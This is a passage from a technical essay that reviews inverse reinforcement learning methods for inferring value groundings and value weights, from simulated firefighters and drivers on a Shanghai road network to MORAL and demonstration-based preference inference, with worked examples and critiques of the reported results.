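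Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the precise form of the noise and on infinite data. Estimating a frequency near 69 per cent to within five percentage points takes about 330 independent answers about the same pair, and even then the difference of 0.8 would be uncertain by more than 0.2 either way. The noise level must also be known. If the sustainability experts make fewer mistakes than the comfort experts, a program that assumes equal noise will overestimate how much routes differ in sustainability, and the scale between the two values will partly reflect who did the labelling.

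Whitfill and Slocum doubt that error rates measure importance at all. They compare two improvements to a chatbot's answer. One removes an obvious spelling mistake, and the other replaces dangerous medical advice with correct advice. Nearly everyone prefers the improved answer in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model treats the improvements as equally large. I see no reason to expect value judgements to be any different. If experts could see how much fuel each route used, they would agree almost unanimously that a route using very slightly less is more sustainable.

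Their remedy is to ask people how much they would pay for the better answer. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements, and labellers reported that each took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than a plain choice. In one experiment, labellers also chose between two whole models that differed on three prompts. A method trained on the amounts picked the labeller's preferred model in 90 per cent of 401 cases, compared with 83 per cent for a method trained on plain choices. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 92 and 33 per cent respectively. This is decent evidence that people can usefully report how strong their preferences are, although nobody actually paid.

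Money is the wrong unit for a grounding because the amount someone would pay for a more sustainable route depends both on how much more sustainable it is and on how much that person cares about sustainability. That amount therefore mixes the grounding with the value system, which the method is meant to keep separate.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest using ratings instead. Experts would rate each trajectory's alignment with a value on a scale from 1 to some number $X$, and the program would use the ratings in place of the alignments when it computes $y$. Whitfill and Slocum object to such scales in general because a rating of 5 does not mean five times as much as a rating of 1. This is not a problem for the grounding method, which uses only the differences between ratings. But the method does require the step from 1 to 2 to be as large as the step from 4 to 5, which is still a strong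 assumption.

Rounding alone can change a choice. Suppose experts rate the city route 4 and the highway 3 on efficiency, and 2 and 4 on sustainability. These ratings are sensible and preserve both rankings, but for the driver with weights (2, 1), each route now scores 10, so a clear preference for the highway has become a tie.

Comparing ratings across values is harder still. Experts will probably give the slowest route a 1 and the fastest a 5, and likewise give a 1 to the route that uses the most fuel and a 5 to the one that uses the least. The rating scale then treats the full range of one value as equal to the full range of the other, whether the routes differ by a minute or by an hour. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use a similar convention for the road network in the experiment, dividing fuel, discomfort and time each by the highest total for any path. Some such convention is unavoidable,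 because how many litres of fuel equal an hour depends on somebody's priorities. Ratings can therefore supply a common scale only if the experts agree on what the endpoints stand for, use the same $X$ for every value, and keep both fixed when the set of routes changes.

The paper also suggests combining many people's plain choices into one graded label. A weakness of this approach is that the share of people who prefer a route measures how much they agree, rather than how much better the route is. If everyone notices that one route is very slightly more comfortable, the label is 1, which stands for an infinite difference.

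### Results in both environments

The experiment avoided all these difficulties by computing every label from the true rewards. To vary the trajectories, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues had the simulated agents take a random action with probability 0.8 and otherwise the best action for the value in question. They drew 10,000 pairs from a pool of 9,000 firefighter trajectories, and 7,000 pairs from a pool of 2,500 routes on a network of 714 road segments in Shanghai. They made sure a chain of comparisons ran through all the training batches, trained each network for 200 iterations, and repeated everything ten times with different random seeds.

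Following the definition of equivalence, the researchers tested whether the learned grounding ranked 1,000 random pairs of trajectories the same way as the true one (first better, second better, or tied) across a range of weights. They counted totals within 0.04 of each other as ties, which affected fewer than 7 per cent of the pairs. On the road network, the rankings matched in every case for all ten sets of weights. The firefighter results were nearly as good.

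| Weight on professionalism | Weight on proximity | Agreement with the true ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 1.0 | 98.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 98.7% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 99.2% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 99.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 99.4% |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 99.5% |

The top and bottom rows involve only one value, so the scale between values doesn't affect them. The four middle rows would be worse if the program had learned professionalism and proximity on different scales, and they aren't. This suggests that the graded labels put the two values on the same scale. But the test may be lenient. Every pointless action lowers the score on both values by a full point, so the number of pointless actions may have decided many of the random pairs, and a moderate error of scale would not have changed those results. A count of the pairs that the two values rank in opposite order would settle this, but the paper doesn't include one.

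The perfect score on the roads is less informative than it looks. The network's three inputs were the fuel, comfort and time costs, and each true reward was one of these, so the program only had to find which one. The network's three weights also had to be positive and sum to one, as the true weights do, which fixed the scale before training began. With the same network, error-free yes-or-no answers could in principle have led to the same result.

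The firefighter network's output range also helped. Comparisons between runs of equal length can't detect a constant added to every reward. However, the network's outputs must lie between −1 and 1, and the true rewards reach both ends of that range, so adding 0.1 to every reward would push some of them above 1. Designers who don't know the true rewards wouldn't know what range to choose.

The labels helped most because they contained no errors, rounding or disagreement between experts. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues did not test noisier or fewer labels, so it is unknown how quickly the results would deteriorate. They acknowledge that needing human experts limits the amount of data in practice. At one minute per pair, 10,000 comparisons would take an expert about 167 hours.

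## Reading drivers' priorities from their routes

After experts have taught a program what each value means in an environment, the program can infer each agent's value weights from the agent's ordinary behavior. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tried this on their simulated firefighters and on simulated drivers. The program recovered the firefighters' weights almost perfectly. It also reproduced every driver's routes, but got some drivers' weights badly wrong.

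### The road network and its drivers

The map comes from a data set that Zhao and Liang (2022) built from taxi journeys in Shanghai for *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*. It covers a small part of the city, with 714 road segments, and each trip ends at a fixed destination. Roads have unlimited capacity, so drivers never delay each other.

The three values are sustainability, comfort and efficiency, which the simulation measures by fuel, discomfort and time. For a road segment, each measure is the segment's length multiplied by a rate that depends only on the type of road.

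| Road type | Fuel | Discomfort | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 12 | 30 | 14.29 |
| Secondary | 9 | 15 | 50 |
| Tertiary | 7 | 8 | 50 |
| Unclassified | 20 | 1 | 25 |
| Residential | 20 | 1 | 66.67 |
| Living street | 25 | 1 | 66.67 |

Primary roads are the fastest and are assumed to be the least comfortable. Driving on tertiary roads uses the least fuel, and a driver who cares only about comfort will take residential streets.

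The ten drivers have weights that are all multiples of one third, and each driver always takes the route with the best weighted total. The firefighters sometimes choose a worse action, but the worse it is, the less often they choose it.

The experiment uses no real drivers' routes. An earlier version of it, in *Value Learning for Value-Aligned Route Choice Modeling via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Bajo and colleagues, 2025), took 100 pairs of starting points and destinations from real trips but generated the routes between them.

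### How the program finds the weights

The program keeps the grounding fixed and looks for weights that would make an agent behave like the one it observes.

1. Record how often the agent takes each action in each state. Call these visitation counts $\mu(s,a)$.
2. Start with arbitrary weights $w_1, \ldots, w_m$.
3. Combine the value rewards into a single reward, $R_j(s,a) = \sum_i w_i R_{v_i}(s,a)$.
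4. Work out how an agent with this reward would behave.
5. Calculate that agent's visitation counts, $\hat{\mu}(s,a)$.
6. Correct the weights according to the difference between the two sets of counts, and return to step 3.

In step 4 the program computes a soft-optimal policy, which favours good actions without ruling out bad ones. It does so by working backwards from the end of the trip with three formulas:

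$$Q(s,a) = R_j(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,U(s'),$$

$$U(s) = \sigma \log \sum_{a} \exp\frac{Q(s,a)}{\sigma}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = \exp\frac{Q(s,a) - U(s)}{\sigma}.$$

$Q(s,a)$ is an action's immediate reward plus the prospects of the state it leads to. $U(s)$ measures a state's prospects as a smoothed maximum of the $Q$ values of its actions. When the noise level $\sigma$ is close to zero, the agent almost always takes the best action, and when it is very large, the agent acts almost at random. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues in effect set $\sigma$ to 1 and generated the firefighters' behaviour with the same formulas, so the program used the firefighters' exact noise level.

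Transport economists arrived at the same recursion independently. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of the field, shows that recursive logit, a standard model of route choice, is mathematically equivalent to maximum-entropy IRL on a road network. But the two traditions can interpret the noise differently, either as a driver's mistakes or as good reasons that the analyst can't see, such as an errand on the way.

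In step 5, the program works forwards from the distribution of starting points. It uses the policy and the transitions to calculate where the agent will probably be after each step, and adds up the expected visits.

The correction in step 6 is

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \lambda \sum_{s,a} \left(\mu(s,a) - \hat{\mu}(s,a)\right) R_{v_i}(s,a),$$

where $\lambda$ is a small step size. The sum is simply the agent's average alignment with value $i$ minus the model's, so this is the feature matching of Ziebart and colleagues, with values in place of lanes and turns.

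The choice between the city route and the highway illustrates one round of this process. Suppose the driver's true weights are 2/3 on efficiency and 1/3 on sustainability, the noise level is 1, and the program starts with equal weights. It predicts that the driver will take the highway on 56.2 per cent of trips, but the driver takes it on only 51.7 per cent. The driver's average is therefore 0.014 better than predicted on efficiency and 0.036 worse on sustainability. The program raises the weight on efficiency, lowers the weight on sustainability, and makes a new prediction.

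### What a choice reveals

An error-free driver gives away much less. If $w$ is the weight on efficiency and $1 - w$ the weight on sustainability, the highway's advantage over the city is

$$-0.3\,w + 0.8\,(1 - w) = 0.8 - 1.1\,w.$$

A driver who takes the highway can therefore have any weight below 8/11 (about 0.727), and observing the same trip again would not narrow that range.

A different trip might narrow the range. Suppose a slow road on another trip saves 0.4 in fuel but loses 0.3 in time. Its advantage is $0.4 - 0.7\,w$, so a driver who avoids it must have a weight on time above 4/7, or about 0.571. Together the two trips place the weight between 0.571 and 0.727. Another trip will narrow this interval only if its limit falls inside it.

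In general, a driver who takes route $\tau$ when $\tau'$ was available must have weights that satisfy

$$\sum_i w_i \left(\mathcal{A}_{v_i}(\tau) - \mathcal{A}_{v_i}(\tau')\right) \geq 0.$$

With three values, the possible weights form a triangle, and each such inequality cuts off part of it along a straight line. The remaining weights form a polygon. A road network has finitely many routes without loops, so it allows only finitely many cuts, and the polygon normally keeps some area. An observer who saw an error-free driver's route from every starting point therefore normally couldn't narrow the weights down to a single point.

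A noisy driver reveals more, just as experts who sometimes err reveal more in their comparisons. If the driver takes the highway with probability $p$, then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{0.8 - 1.1\,w}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w = \frac{0.8 - \sigma \log\frac{p}{1-p}}{1.1}.$$

Suppose the driver takes the highway on 66 per cent of trips. If the noise level is 0.1, the weight on efficiency is 0.67. But an observer who believes the noise level is 0.2 will calculate 0.61, and one who believes it is 1 will calculate 0.12. From the frequency at a single fork, an observer can't tell whether the driver is nearly indifferent between the roads or has a clear preference but chooses carelessly.

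A second fork can determine both the driver's weight and the noise level. If the same driver takes the slow road there on 34 per cent of trips, the two forks give two equations, and the only solution is a weight of 0.67 and a noise level of 0.1. This works only if the driver is equally careless at both forks, which real drivers may not be. People probably pay more attention at an unfamiliar motorway junction than on the way home.

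Too much or too little noise makes the weight harder to estimate. At a noise level of 0.1, a hundred trips would locate the weight to within about 0.04. At a noise level of 1, the margin would be about 0.36, because the driver's preference hardly affects the choice. At 0.01, the driver would take the highway 99.9 per cent of the time, so a hundred trips would most likely all be the same.

### Results for firefighters and drivers

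Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues simulated six kinds of firefighter, from one who cares only about proximity to one who cares only about professionalism. With the true grounding, the program recovered all six sets of weights to three decimal places. With the learned grounding, which contains small errors, no weight was off by more than 0.002. For example, (0.4, 0.6) came back as (0.401, 0.601). These weights sum to slightly more than one, so apparently the program didn't force them to sum to one and estimated their overall scale too. It could do this because the noise level was known.

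The learned weights also ranked random pairs of firefighter trajectories correctly more than 99 per cent of the time. These included pairs in which both trajectories were poor, even though the program was trained only on the firefighters' normal behaviour.

The drivers' weights are in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency.

| True weights | Learned weights | Random comparisons predicted correctly |
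|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | (0.012, 0.011, 0.977) | 99.2% |
| (0, 0.33, 0.67) | (0.148, 0.405, 0.447) | 95.0% |
| (0, 0.67, 0.33) | (0.127, 0.695, 0.178) | 98.3% |
| (0, 1, 0) | (0.009, 0.982, 0.009) | 99.8% |
| (0.33, 0.67, 0) | (0.286, 0.667, 0.047) | 99.6% |
| (0.67, 0.33, 0) | (0.541, 0.318, 0.141) | 97.8% |
| (1, 0, 0) | (0.941, 0.004, 0.055) | 99.0% |
| (0.67, 0, 0.33) | (0.615, 0.007, 0.377) | 98.6% |
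| (0.33, 0, 0.67) | (0.409, 0.017, 0.574) | 98.1% |
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.335, 0.351, 0.314) | 98.3% |

In every run, the learned weights produced the same routes as the true ones from every starting point, apart from ties. But they misrepresent the priorities of the driver with true weights (0, 0.33, 0.67). This driver doesn't care about sustainability and cares twice as much about efficiency as about comfort, whereas the learned weights give sustainability some weight and the other two about equal weight. These figures are averages over ten runs, so single runs may have been further off.

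For this driver, the program also ranked 5 per cent of random pairs of trajectories wrongly. Since a value system is a ranking of trajectories, the program didn't quite recover the driver's value system. The mistakes concern routes that the driver would never choose freely. They are harmless in a navigation app that only has to propose the driver's favourite route, but they matter more when software agents negotiate for people, because the agents often have to compromise on an option that is nobody's first choice.

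### Correlated values or error-free drivers?

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say the weights were wrong because sustainability and efficiency are correlated. For instance, driving on primary roads takes less fuel and less time than driving on residential streets, so some weight can shift from one value to the other without changing the best route.

The results support this. The largest errors mostly shift weight between efficiency and sustainability, while the weight on comfort stays fairly accurate. The two values also hardly conflict on this network. A driver who cares only about efficiency uses just 2.4 per cent more fuel on average than one who cares only about sustainability, and reduces travel time by only about 1 per cent. A driver who cares only about comfort uses 22 per cent more fuel than necessary and takes 13 per cent longer.

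The average scores of the driver with weights (0, 0.33, 0.67) and the driver with equal weights differ by no more than 0.002 on any of the three values. Both average roughly −6.8, −9.0 and −4.8. They must be taking almost the same routes, although the first ignores sustainability and the second gives it a third of the total weight, so no method could reliably tell them apart by watching them drive.

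But correlation can't be the whole explanation. In the choice between the city and the highway, the values conflict completely, yet even an error-free driver's choice is consistent with most of the possible weights. The firefighters' values are also correlated, since every pointless action lowers both by a full point, yet the method recovered their weights almost exactly.

The firefighters were noisy, but the drivers were not. If the drivers had been noisy, moving weight from efficiency to sustainability would have slightly changed how often they used each road, and the program would have detected the change. The frequencies would stay the same only if fuel and time differed in exactly the same proportion between all routes. I think the two explanations work together. Error-free driving is consistent with a whole region of weights, and the correlation extends that region in the direction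 that trades sustainability against efficiency. The environments also differ in other ways, including the number of values, so noise may not be the only cause of the different results. Repeating the road experiment with noisy drivers would test this explanation, but the paper doesn't report such a run.

The search method may explain where in the region the program ends up. A soft-optimal policy always gives some probability to worse roads, so it can never exactly match a driver who makes no errors. The reported mismatch is exactly zero, so the program presumably compared best routes with best routes here, although the pseudo-code describes only the soft version. If so, the correction in step 6 becomes zero as soon as the routes agree, and the search stops at the first weights that reproduce the driver's routes. For all nine drivers with unequal weights, the estimates were closer to equal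 weights than the true values are, as one would expect if the searches started, on average, at equal weights. Also, when a true weight is zero, the estimate can only err upwards. The good result for the driver with equal weights may therefore be due more to the starting point than to the routes.

### Exact counts and sampled trips

In both environments, the program received more information than any real observer could have. Step 1 is supposed to use recorded trajectories, but Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues calculated the visitation counts from the agents' true policies, which is equivalent to watching each agent forever.

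More data on the drivers would therefore not have helped. An observer with a few dozen recorded trips would see fewer choices and have to consider an even larger region of weights.

For the firefighters, this means that an error of 0.002 is a best case. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also sampled 1,000 runs from each policy to compare average alignments, and these averages vary by roughly 0.04. Shifting 0.2 of the weight from one value to the other changes the averages by only about 0.13. As a rough estimate, then, weights learned from 1,000 recorded runs would be off by a few hundredths. That is still a good result, but the error is more than ten times the reported one, and 1,000 runs would be hard to collect from real firefighters.

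Correlated values would also make it harder to infer a noisy agent's priorities from limited data. Suppose one road beats another by 0.5 on efficiency and by 0.6 on sustainability. Its advantage is $0.6 - 0.1\,w$, which barely depends on the driver's priorities. At a noise level of 1, an observer would need about 130 times as many trips at this fork as at the one between the city and the highway to estimate the weight equally well, a difference that does not appear when the counts are exact.

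### Routes of real travellers

Ziebart and colleagues fitted one set of weights to the routes of 25 taxi drivers. Later studies of real routes have generally still fitted a single reward, but a more flexible one and with much more data.

Zhao and Liang started with GPS traces from 10,609 taxis over six days in April 2015. They kept only trips with a passenger on board and dropped those shorter than 15 road segments, because drivers took the shortest path on about 80 per cent of these short trips. This left 24,470 trips. Their neural network learned a reward that depends on the road, the turn and the position of the destination, and it predicted routes better than conventional models, even to destinations that were missing from the training data. The reward's inputs don't include who is driving, so it describes taxi drivers in general.

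*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes and colleagues, 2023) is the largest published study. They trained on 110 million trips over a road graph with about 200 million states, and the final model has 360 million parameters. For driving worldwide, it predicted 49.6 per cent of routes exactly, compared with 42.8 per cent for the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Each region has its own reward, and a reward from one region predicted routes less well in others, so preferences or local conditions seem to vary by region. Barnes and colleagues leave differences between individual people to future work.

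Most of the 360 million parameters each adjust the reward for a single road segment, and one of them shows why it is hard to infer drivers' priorities from such a reward. In Nottingham, the map wrongly listed a road as private because it has a gate, but the gate is never closed and drivers used the road all the time. The model compensated by giving that segment a large bonus, which improved its predictions but doesn't mean that drivers especially like the road.

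A model with only three weights can't learn such a correction, but such errors would still affect its weights. If the gated road is also the quickest way through and the program has it marked as closed, people's routes will look inexplicable, and the program will adjust the weights to fit them. Tran and colleagues give a similar example of a commuter who avoids a toll road. The commuter may dislike paying, but may also have to drop a child at school by a certain time, lack access to a suitable vehicle, or not know the road well. The GPS record may have a gap, or the real reason may be traffic from other drivers. An unrestricted reward can incorporate all of these influences.

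More recent work does look at individuals. In *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories*, Kim, Kang and Sohn (2026) start from earlier findings that only 40 to 60 per cent of travellers take the objectively fastest route. They assume that everyone takes the route that seems shortest to them. A neural network uses details of the traveller, the trip and the traffic to estimate how undesirable each road segment seems to that person on that trip. An ordinary shortest-path algorithm then finds the best route by these estimates, and training adjusts the network until this route overlaps as much as possible with the real one. On real vehicle trajectories, the method reproduced routes better than the route choice models they compared it with.

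Their method faces the same ambiguity as the simulated drivers. A small change in the perceived costs usually leaves the shortest route unchanged, so the training error is flat almost everywhere and jumps where a different route becomes the shortest. To decide how to adjust the costs next, the program shifts them slightly in favour of the observed route, adds the same random noise to the old and shifted costs, and compares the shortest route under each.

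This makes training possible, but many sets of costs still fit the same trip, so Kim and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the perceived costs close to observed travel times. The penalty fixes the scale of the costs and rules out extreme estimates. But where a person's routes give little evidence of their priorities, it also makes the model default to describing someone who cares about time. A similar penalty could pick one set of weights from the region that fits a simulated driver, but the researcher's choice of penalty, not the driver's behavior, would determine which set within that region is picked.

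The perceived cost of each road segment is also a single number that mixes fuel, comfort, time and habit. To derive a value system from these numbers, someone would still have to supply a grounding and split each number up.

Nobody knows real travellers' true weights, and Tran and colleagues argue that predicting unseen trips on the same network is no substitute for checking them. A better test would be to introduce a toll or close a road, for example, and see whether the learned preferences predict what people do next. They found little evidence of this kind in the studies they reviewed.

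## Learning norms from demonstrations and weights from questions

Many different weights can lead an error-free driver to the same routes, so watching the driver longer doesn't help identify the weights, but a program could also ask questions. *MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that does this, called multi-objective reinforced active learning. It learns the rewards from demonstrations and the weights from a person's comparisons, the reverse of the firefighter and driver experiments. The demonstrators may follow conflicting norms. For instance, one may always stop to help people while another always stops to clean. The person who answers the questions decides how to balance these norms.

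### One reward for each demonstrator

The simplest way to learn from several demonstrators is to pool their demonstrations and imitate them all. Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest*, prove that this can fail even with unlimited data. If one driver favours speed and another safety, the imitator may drive fast in some places and cautiously in others, which serves neither aim well. In the environment used for the proof, another policy beats the imitator on every objective by a third of the highest possible return.

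Keeping the recordings separate avoids this but wastes data, because good drivers with different priorities do the same thing in most situations. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues therefore pool the recordings only in states where they have observed no disagreement. The number of examples needed from each demonstrator then depends on how many states the demonstrators disagree about rather than on the size of the whole environment. Their algorithm produces one policy per demonstrator and no rewards, so a user cannot use it to set a new compromise between the demonstrators.

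MORAL keeps the recordings separate and learns a reward from each set by adversarial IRL, a version of maximum-entropy IRL that works with neural networks. It trains two things against each other: a policy $\pi$ that tries to act like the demonstrator, and a classifier that tries to tell the demonstrator's actions from the policy's. The classifier's estimate that an action came from the demonstrator is

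$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)},$$

where $f$ is a neural network. The policy earns $\log D - \log(1-D)$ for each action, which simplifies to $f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$. Suppose $f$ is −1 for some action and the policy takes it 10 per cent of the time. Then $D$ is 0.79, so the action looks like the demonstrator's, and the policy earns 1.3 for it and learns to take it more often. At a frequency of 37 per cent, $D$ would be exactly one half.

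After training, MORAL keeps $f$ as that demonstrator's reward function. To keep the demonstrators' rewards on a similar scale, it divides each one by the size of the return that the imitating policy earns under it. Designers can also add a hand-written reward for the agent's main task.

### From answers to weights

The program keeps a probability distribution over possible weight vectors. At first, it treats every non-negative weight vector of length at most one as equally likely. After each comparison, it multiplies the probability of each weight vector by the probability, under the Bradley-Terry model, that a person with those weights would have given that answer. It then rescales the results to sum to one.

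An example with three candidates shows how one update works. Suppose trajectory A earns 3 on the helper's reward and 1 on the cleaner's, trajectory B earns 1 and 3, and the person prefers A.

| Weights (helper, cleaner) | Probability before | Chance of answering "A" | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.8) | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.51 |

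The average weight on the helper's reward rises from 0.50 to 0.61. Until the next question, the agent trains on 0.61 times the helper's reward plus 0.39 times the cleaner's. If the returns had been ten times as large, this one answer would have nearly eliminated the first candidate. Peschl and colleagues rescale the rewards to prevent this.

To choose a question, the program samples pairs of trajectories from the agent's current behaviour. For each of the two possible answers, it calculates how much probability that answer would remove on average, and it scores the pair by the smaller of the two amounts:

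$$\min\left(\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\left[1 - P(\tau \succ \tau' \mid \mathbf{w})\right],\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\left[1 - P(\tau' \succ \tau \mid \mathbf{w})\right]\right).$$

The next question is about the pair with the highest score. The pair A and B scores 0.5. If one trajectory beat another by 1 on both rewards, that pair would score only 0.27, which is appropriate because all three candidates predict the same answer.

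Taken literally, the formula also gives two identical trajectories the maximum score of 0.5, although the answer would reveal nothing. The appendix describes a simplified answer model for updating the distribution. Identical trajectories would score zero under that model, so the problem disappears if the program also used it to choose questions. Many later methods instead maximise the expected information gain, which is how much an answer should reduce the uncertainty about the weights. This gain is about 0.15 bits for A and B, and zero for both of the useless pairs.

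Training a single policy throughout saves a lot of computation, because the program never has to work out the best policy for every possible set of weights. Peschl and colleagues also prove what this policy is a compromise between. Each learned reward defines a maximum-entropy distribution over trajectories, $p_i$, which describes how that demonstrator tends to behave. For fixed weights that sum to one, and with a bonus for varied behaviour, the best policy minimises

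$$\sum_i w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\tau)\,\|\,p_i(\tau)\right),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution departs from another. The proof takes a few lines. Each divergence equals the expected log-probability of the policy's actions minus the expected reward from demonstrator $i$, plus a constant. In the weighted sum, the rewards combine into the weighted reward and the constants don't affect the choice of policy. The weights therefore set how closely the agent should resemble each demonstrator.

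### The emergency and the deliveries

Peschl and colleagues tested MORAL in two grid worlds, with programs standing in for both the demonstrators and the person answering.

In the emergency scenario, six people are lost on a 6 × 6 grid with a fire extinguisher in one corner, and the agent has 75 steps. The agent gets a hand-written reward for every step it spends at the extinguisher. The reward for rescuing people is learned from 50 demonstrations by an agent trained only to rescue. The simulated person always prefers the trajectory that saves more people, and considers the fire only when both save the same number. The weighted sum has to approximate this strict ranking with very unequal weights.

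After 10 questions, the MORAL agent reliably saved everyone but neglected the fire. After 25, it saved 5.76 people on average and scored 40.1 on firefighting. The researchers also trained an agent with deep reinforcement learning from human preferences (DRLHP), which learns one reward network from comparisons alone. After 1,000 comparisons, that agent saved 5.62 people but scored only 12.3 on firefighting. MORAL needed fewer questions mainly because it started with two rewards and had to learn only how to balance them, whereas DRLHP had to learn from the comparisons that people and fires matter at all.

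The delivery world is a 16 × 16 grid where the agent has 50 steps to deliver packages, help people and clean tiles, with 12 of each available. The grid also has eight vases, which break if the agent steps on them. One demonstrator helps, the other cleans, and both avoid the vases. Deliveries have a hand-written reward that ignores vases. The researchers varied the desired ratio of deliveries, help and cleaning, using the numbers 1 to 3 for each, and ran MORAL with 25 questions for each ratio.

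The resulting policies covered a wide range of trade-offs, and most matched the desired ratio closely. DRLHP, with 5,000 comparisons, only roughly matched the ratios in the three cases tested, and in two of them it didn't learn to avoid vases. But this comparison favours MORAL, because the researchers rewarded DRLHP for coming close to the results MORAL had already achieved.

The simulated person's answers depended only on the proportions of the three activities, so someone who wanted equal amounts would prefer one delivery, one person helped and one tile cleaned to six deliveries, five people helped and five tiles cleaned. No weighted sum with positive weights can represent that preference. The measure of success used the same proportions, so an agent that did very little could in principle have scored perfectly. The better evidence of success is that few of the policies were dominated by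 others.

### Conflicting norms, hostile answers and noise

The demonstrators in the delivery world disagree about helping and cleaning, so the agent uses a person's answers to questions to decide how much weight to give each. The answers have almost no influence on how it treats vases, which the demonstrators agree about. When the researchers left out the delivery reward and had the simulated person always prefer the trajectory with more broken vases, the agent still broke fewer and fewer vases as training went on.

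A little algebra shows why. Suppose that the learned rewards were exactly "help + vases" and "clean + vases", where "vases" stands for keeping them intact. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the total would be

$$w_1\,\text{help} + w_2\,\text{clean} + (w_1 + w_2)\,\text{vases}.$$

Since neither weight can be negative, no answers can cause the combined reward to reward the agent for breaking vases in itself. Peschl and colleagues note that this protection works only if every reward being combined encourages safe behaviour. The delivery reward doesn't, and agents that put more weight on deliveries broke more vases.

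Random mistakes did more damage. With 50 questions, replacing 10 per cent of the answers with random ones sharply increased the mismatch between the agent's behaviour and the desired ratio, though adding more random answers increased it less. When the program picked pairs of trajectories at random, 50 questions gave a worse match than 25, possibly because an agent's recent trajectories resemble each other and random pairs seldom show a real conflict. Well-chosen questions with 30 per cent random answers still did slightly better than randomly chosen questions with error-free answers.

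Inconsistent answers can look like balanced priorities, just as careless driving can. If the person in the worked example preferred A the first time and B the second, the average weight would return to 0.50 and the middle candidate would become the most likely, at 41 per cent. MORAL's own distribution can account for some inconsistency because it includes short weight vectors, which predict less consistent answers. Nobody has shown how well this would work with real people, because the study had no human participants.

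### What a demonstrator's reward stands for

The formula for the vases also shows the main weakness of learning rewards this way. No weights suit a user who wants deliveries made and vases left intact but doesn't care about helping or cleaning, because vases get weight only through a demonstrator who also helps or cleans. A weight of 0.6 on the first demonstrator is how much the agent should behave like that person, and it would be wrong to report it as a weight of 0.6 on helping. A grounding learned from comparisons on one value at a time would separate helping from keeping vases intact.

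Adversarial IRL makes the rewards even harder to interpret. If training succeeds completely, the policy matches the demonstrator and the classifier does no better than chance, so $\exp f(s,a)$ equals the probability that the demonstrator takes the action. The reward then measures how typical the action is of the demonstrator, which may have little to do with how much good it does. Peschl and colleagues found that new agents trained on the learned rewards performed worse than the original imitators, and concluded that the rewards were entangled with the situations those imitators had visited.

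Demonstrations can still teach a program values that a designer might forget to list. In the delivery world, the demonstrators showed the program that vases matter without being told to. MORAL's approach seems better for an agent that has to behave acceptably, but it can't provide a value system that people can read, compare and negotiate over unless each demonstrator happens to pursue exactly one value.

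### Inferring weights when the rewards are given

If designers can write the reward for each objective themselves, only the weights remain to be learned, and each weight applies to a named objective. Lu, Mannion and Mason (2024), in *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, treat learning the weights as an ordinary prediction problem. They train an agent that can act on any weights and have it generate demonstrations for a fine grid of weights. In half of these demonstrations, the agent sometimes takes its second- or third-best action. A neural network then learns to predict the weights from a demonstration's total reward on each objective. This method needs no questions, and the trained network predicts the weights immediately, whereas the two older methods they compared it with train a new agent for each guess at the weights.

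In a treasure-hunting game with two objectives, time and treasure, the network was right every time, even though half of the demonstrations were flawed. In a road-crossing game with five objectives, its error was 95 to 98 per cent lower than that of the older methods. In the treasure game, however, Lu and colleagues count an answer as right if it leads to the same policy as the true weights. When many weights produce the same demonstration, a network trained to minimise squared error predicts their average. For a driver who always takes the highway over the city route, it would predict an efficiency weight of about 0.36, the middle of the range from 0 to 0.727. That weight correctly predicts the driver's choice of the highway, but it is far off if the driver's true weight is 2/3.

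In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) compared learning weights from real people's demonstrations, preferences and written instructions. A simulated robot searches a house for an object, with five objectives that include speed, safety and exploration. They first trained one policy that takes the weights as an input. To learn from a demonstration, they adjusted the weights until this policy gave the person's actions the highest probability. They also asked people to compare single trajectories or groups of trajectories, and asked ChatGPT to turn a written instruction into weights.

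They measured how similar the weights were to those chosen by human experts (1 means the same proportions). They also showed people a scenario, such as finding an object without waking a child, with two trajectories, and recorded how often people preferred the one generated for that scenario. Random guessing would pick that trajectory 50 per cent of the time.

| Source of the weights | Amount | Similarity to experts' weights | Intended trajectory preferred |
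|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 1 | 0.71 | 55.6% |
| Comparisons of single trajectories | 50 | 0.36 | 55.2% |
| Comparisons of groups of two | 25 | 0.94 | 65.0% |
| Comparisons of groups of five | 10 | 0.86 | 58.8% |
| Written instruction | 1 | 0.61 | 60.0% |

Group comparisons did best but saved no viewing time, because all three kinds of comparison in the table involve watching 100 trajectories. Single comparisons reached a similarity of 0.90 only after 500 answers.

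The similarity scores make the weaker methods look better than they are. The prompt for ChatGPT includes the example weights (0.05, 0.1, 0.65, 0.1, 0.1), and five equal weights would have a similarity of 0.66 to these. If the experts' weights were about as uneven, the single demonstration did little better than equal weights would. The written instruction scored lower on similarity but higher in human evaluation, which suggests that the experts' weights are also an imperfect standard.

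### Adding questions to demonstrations

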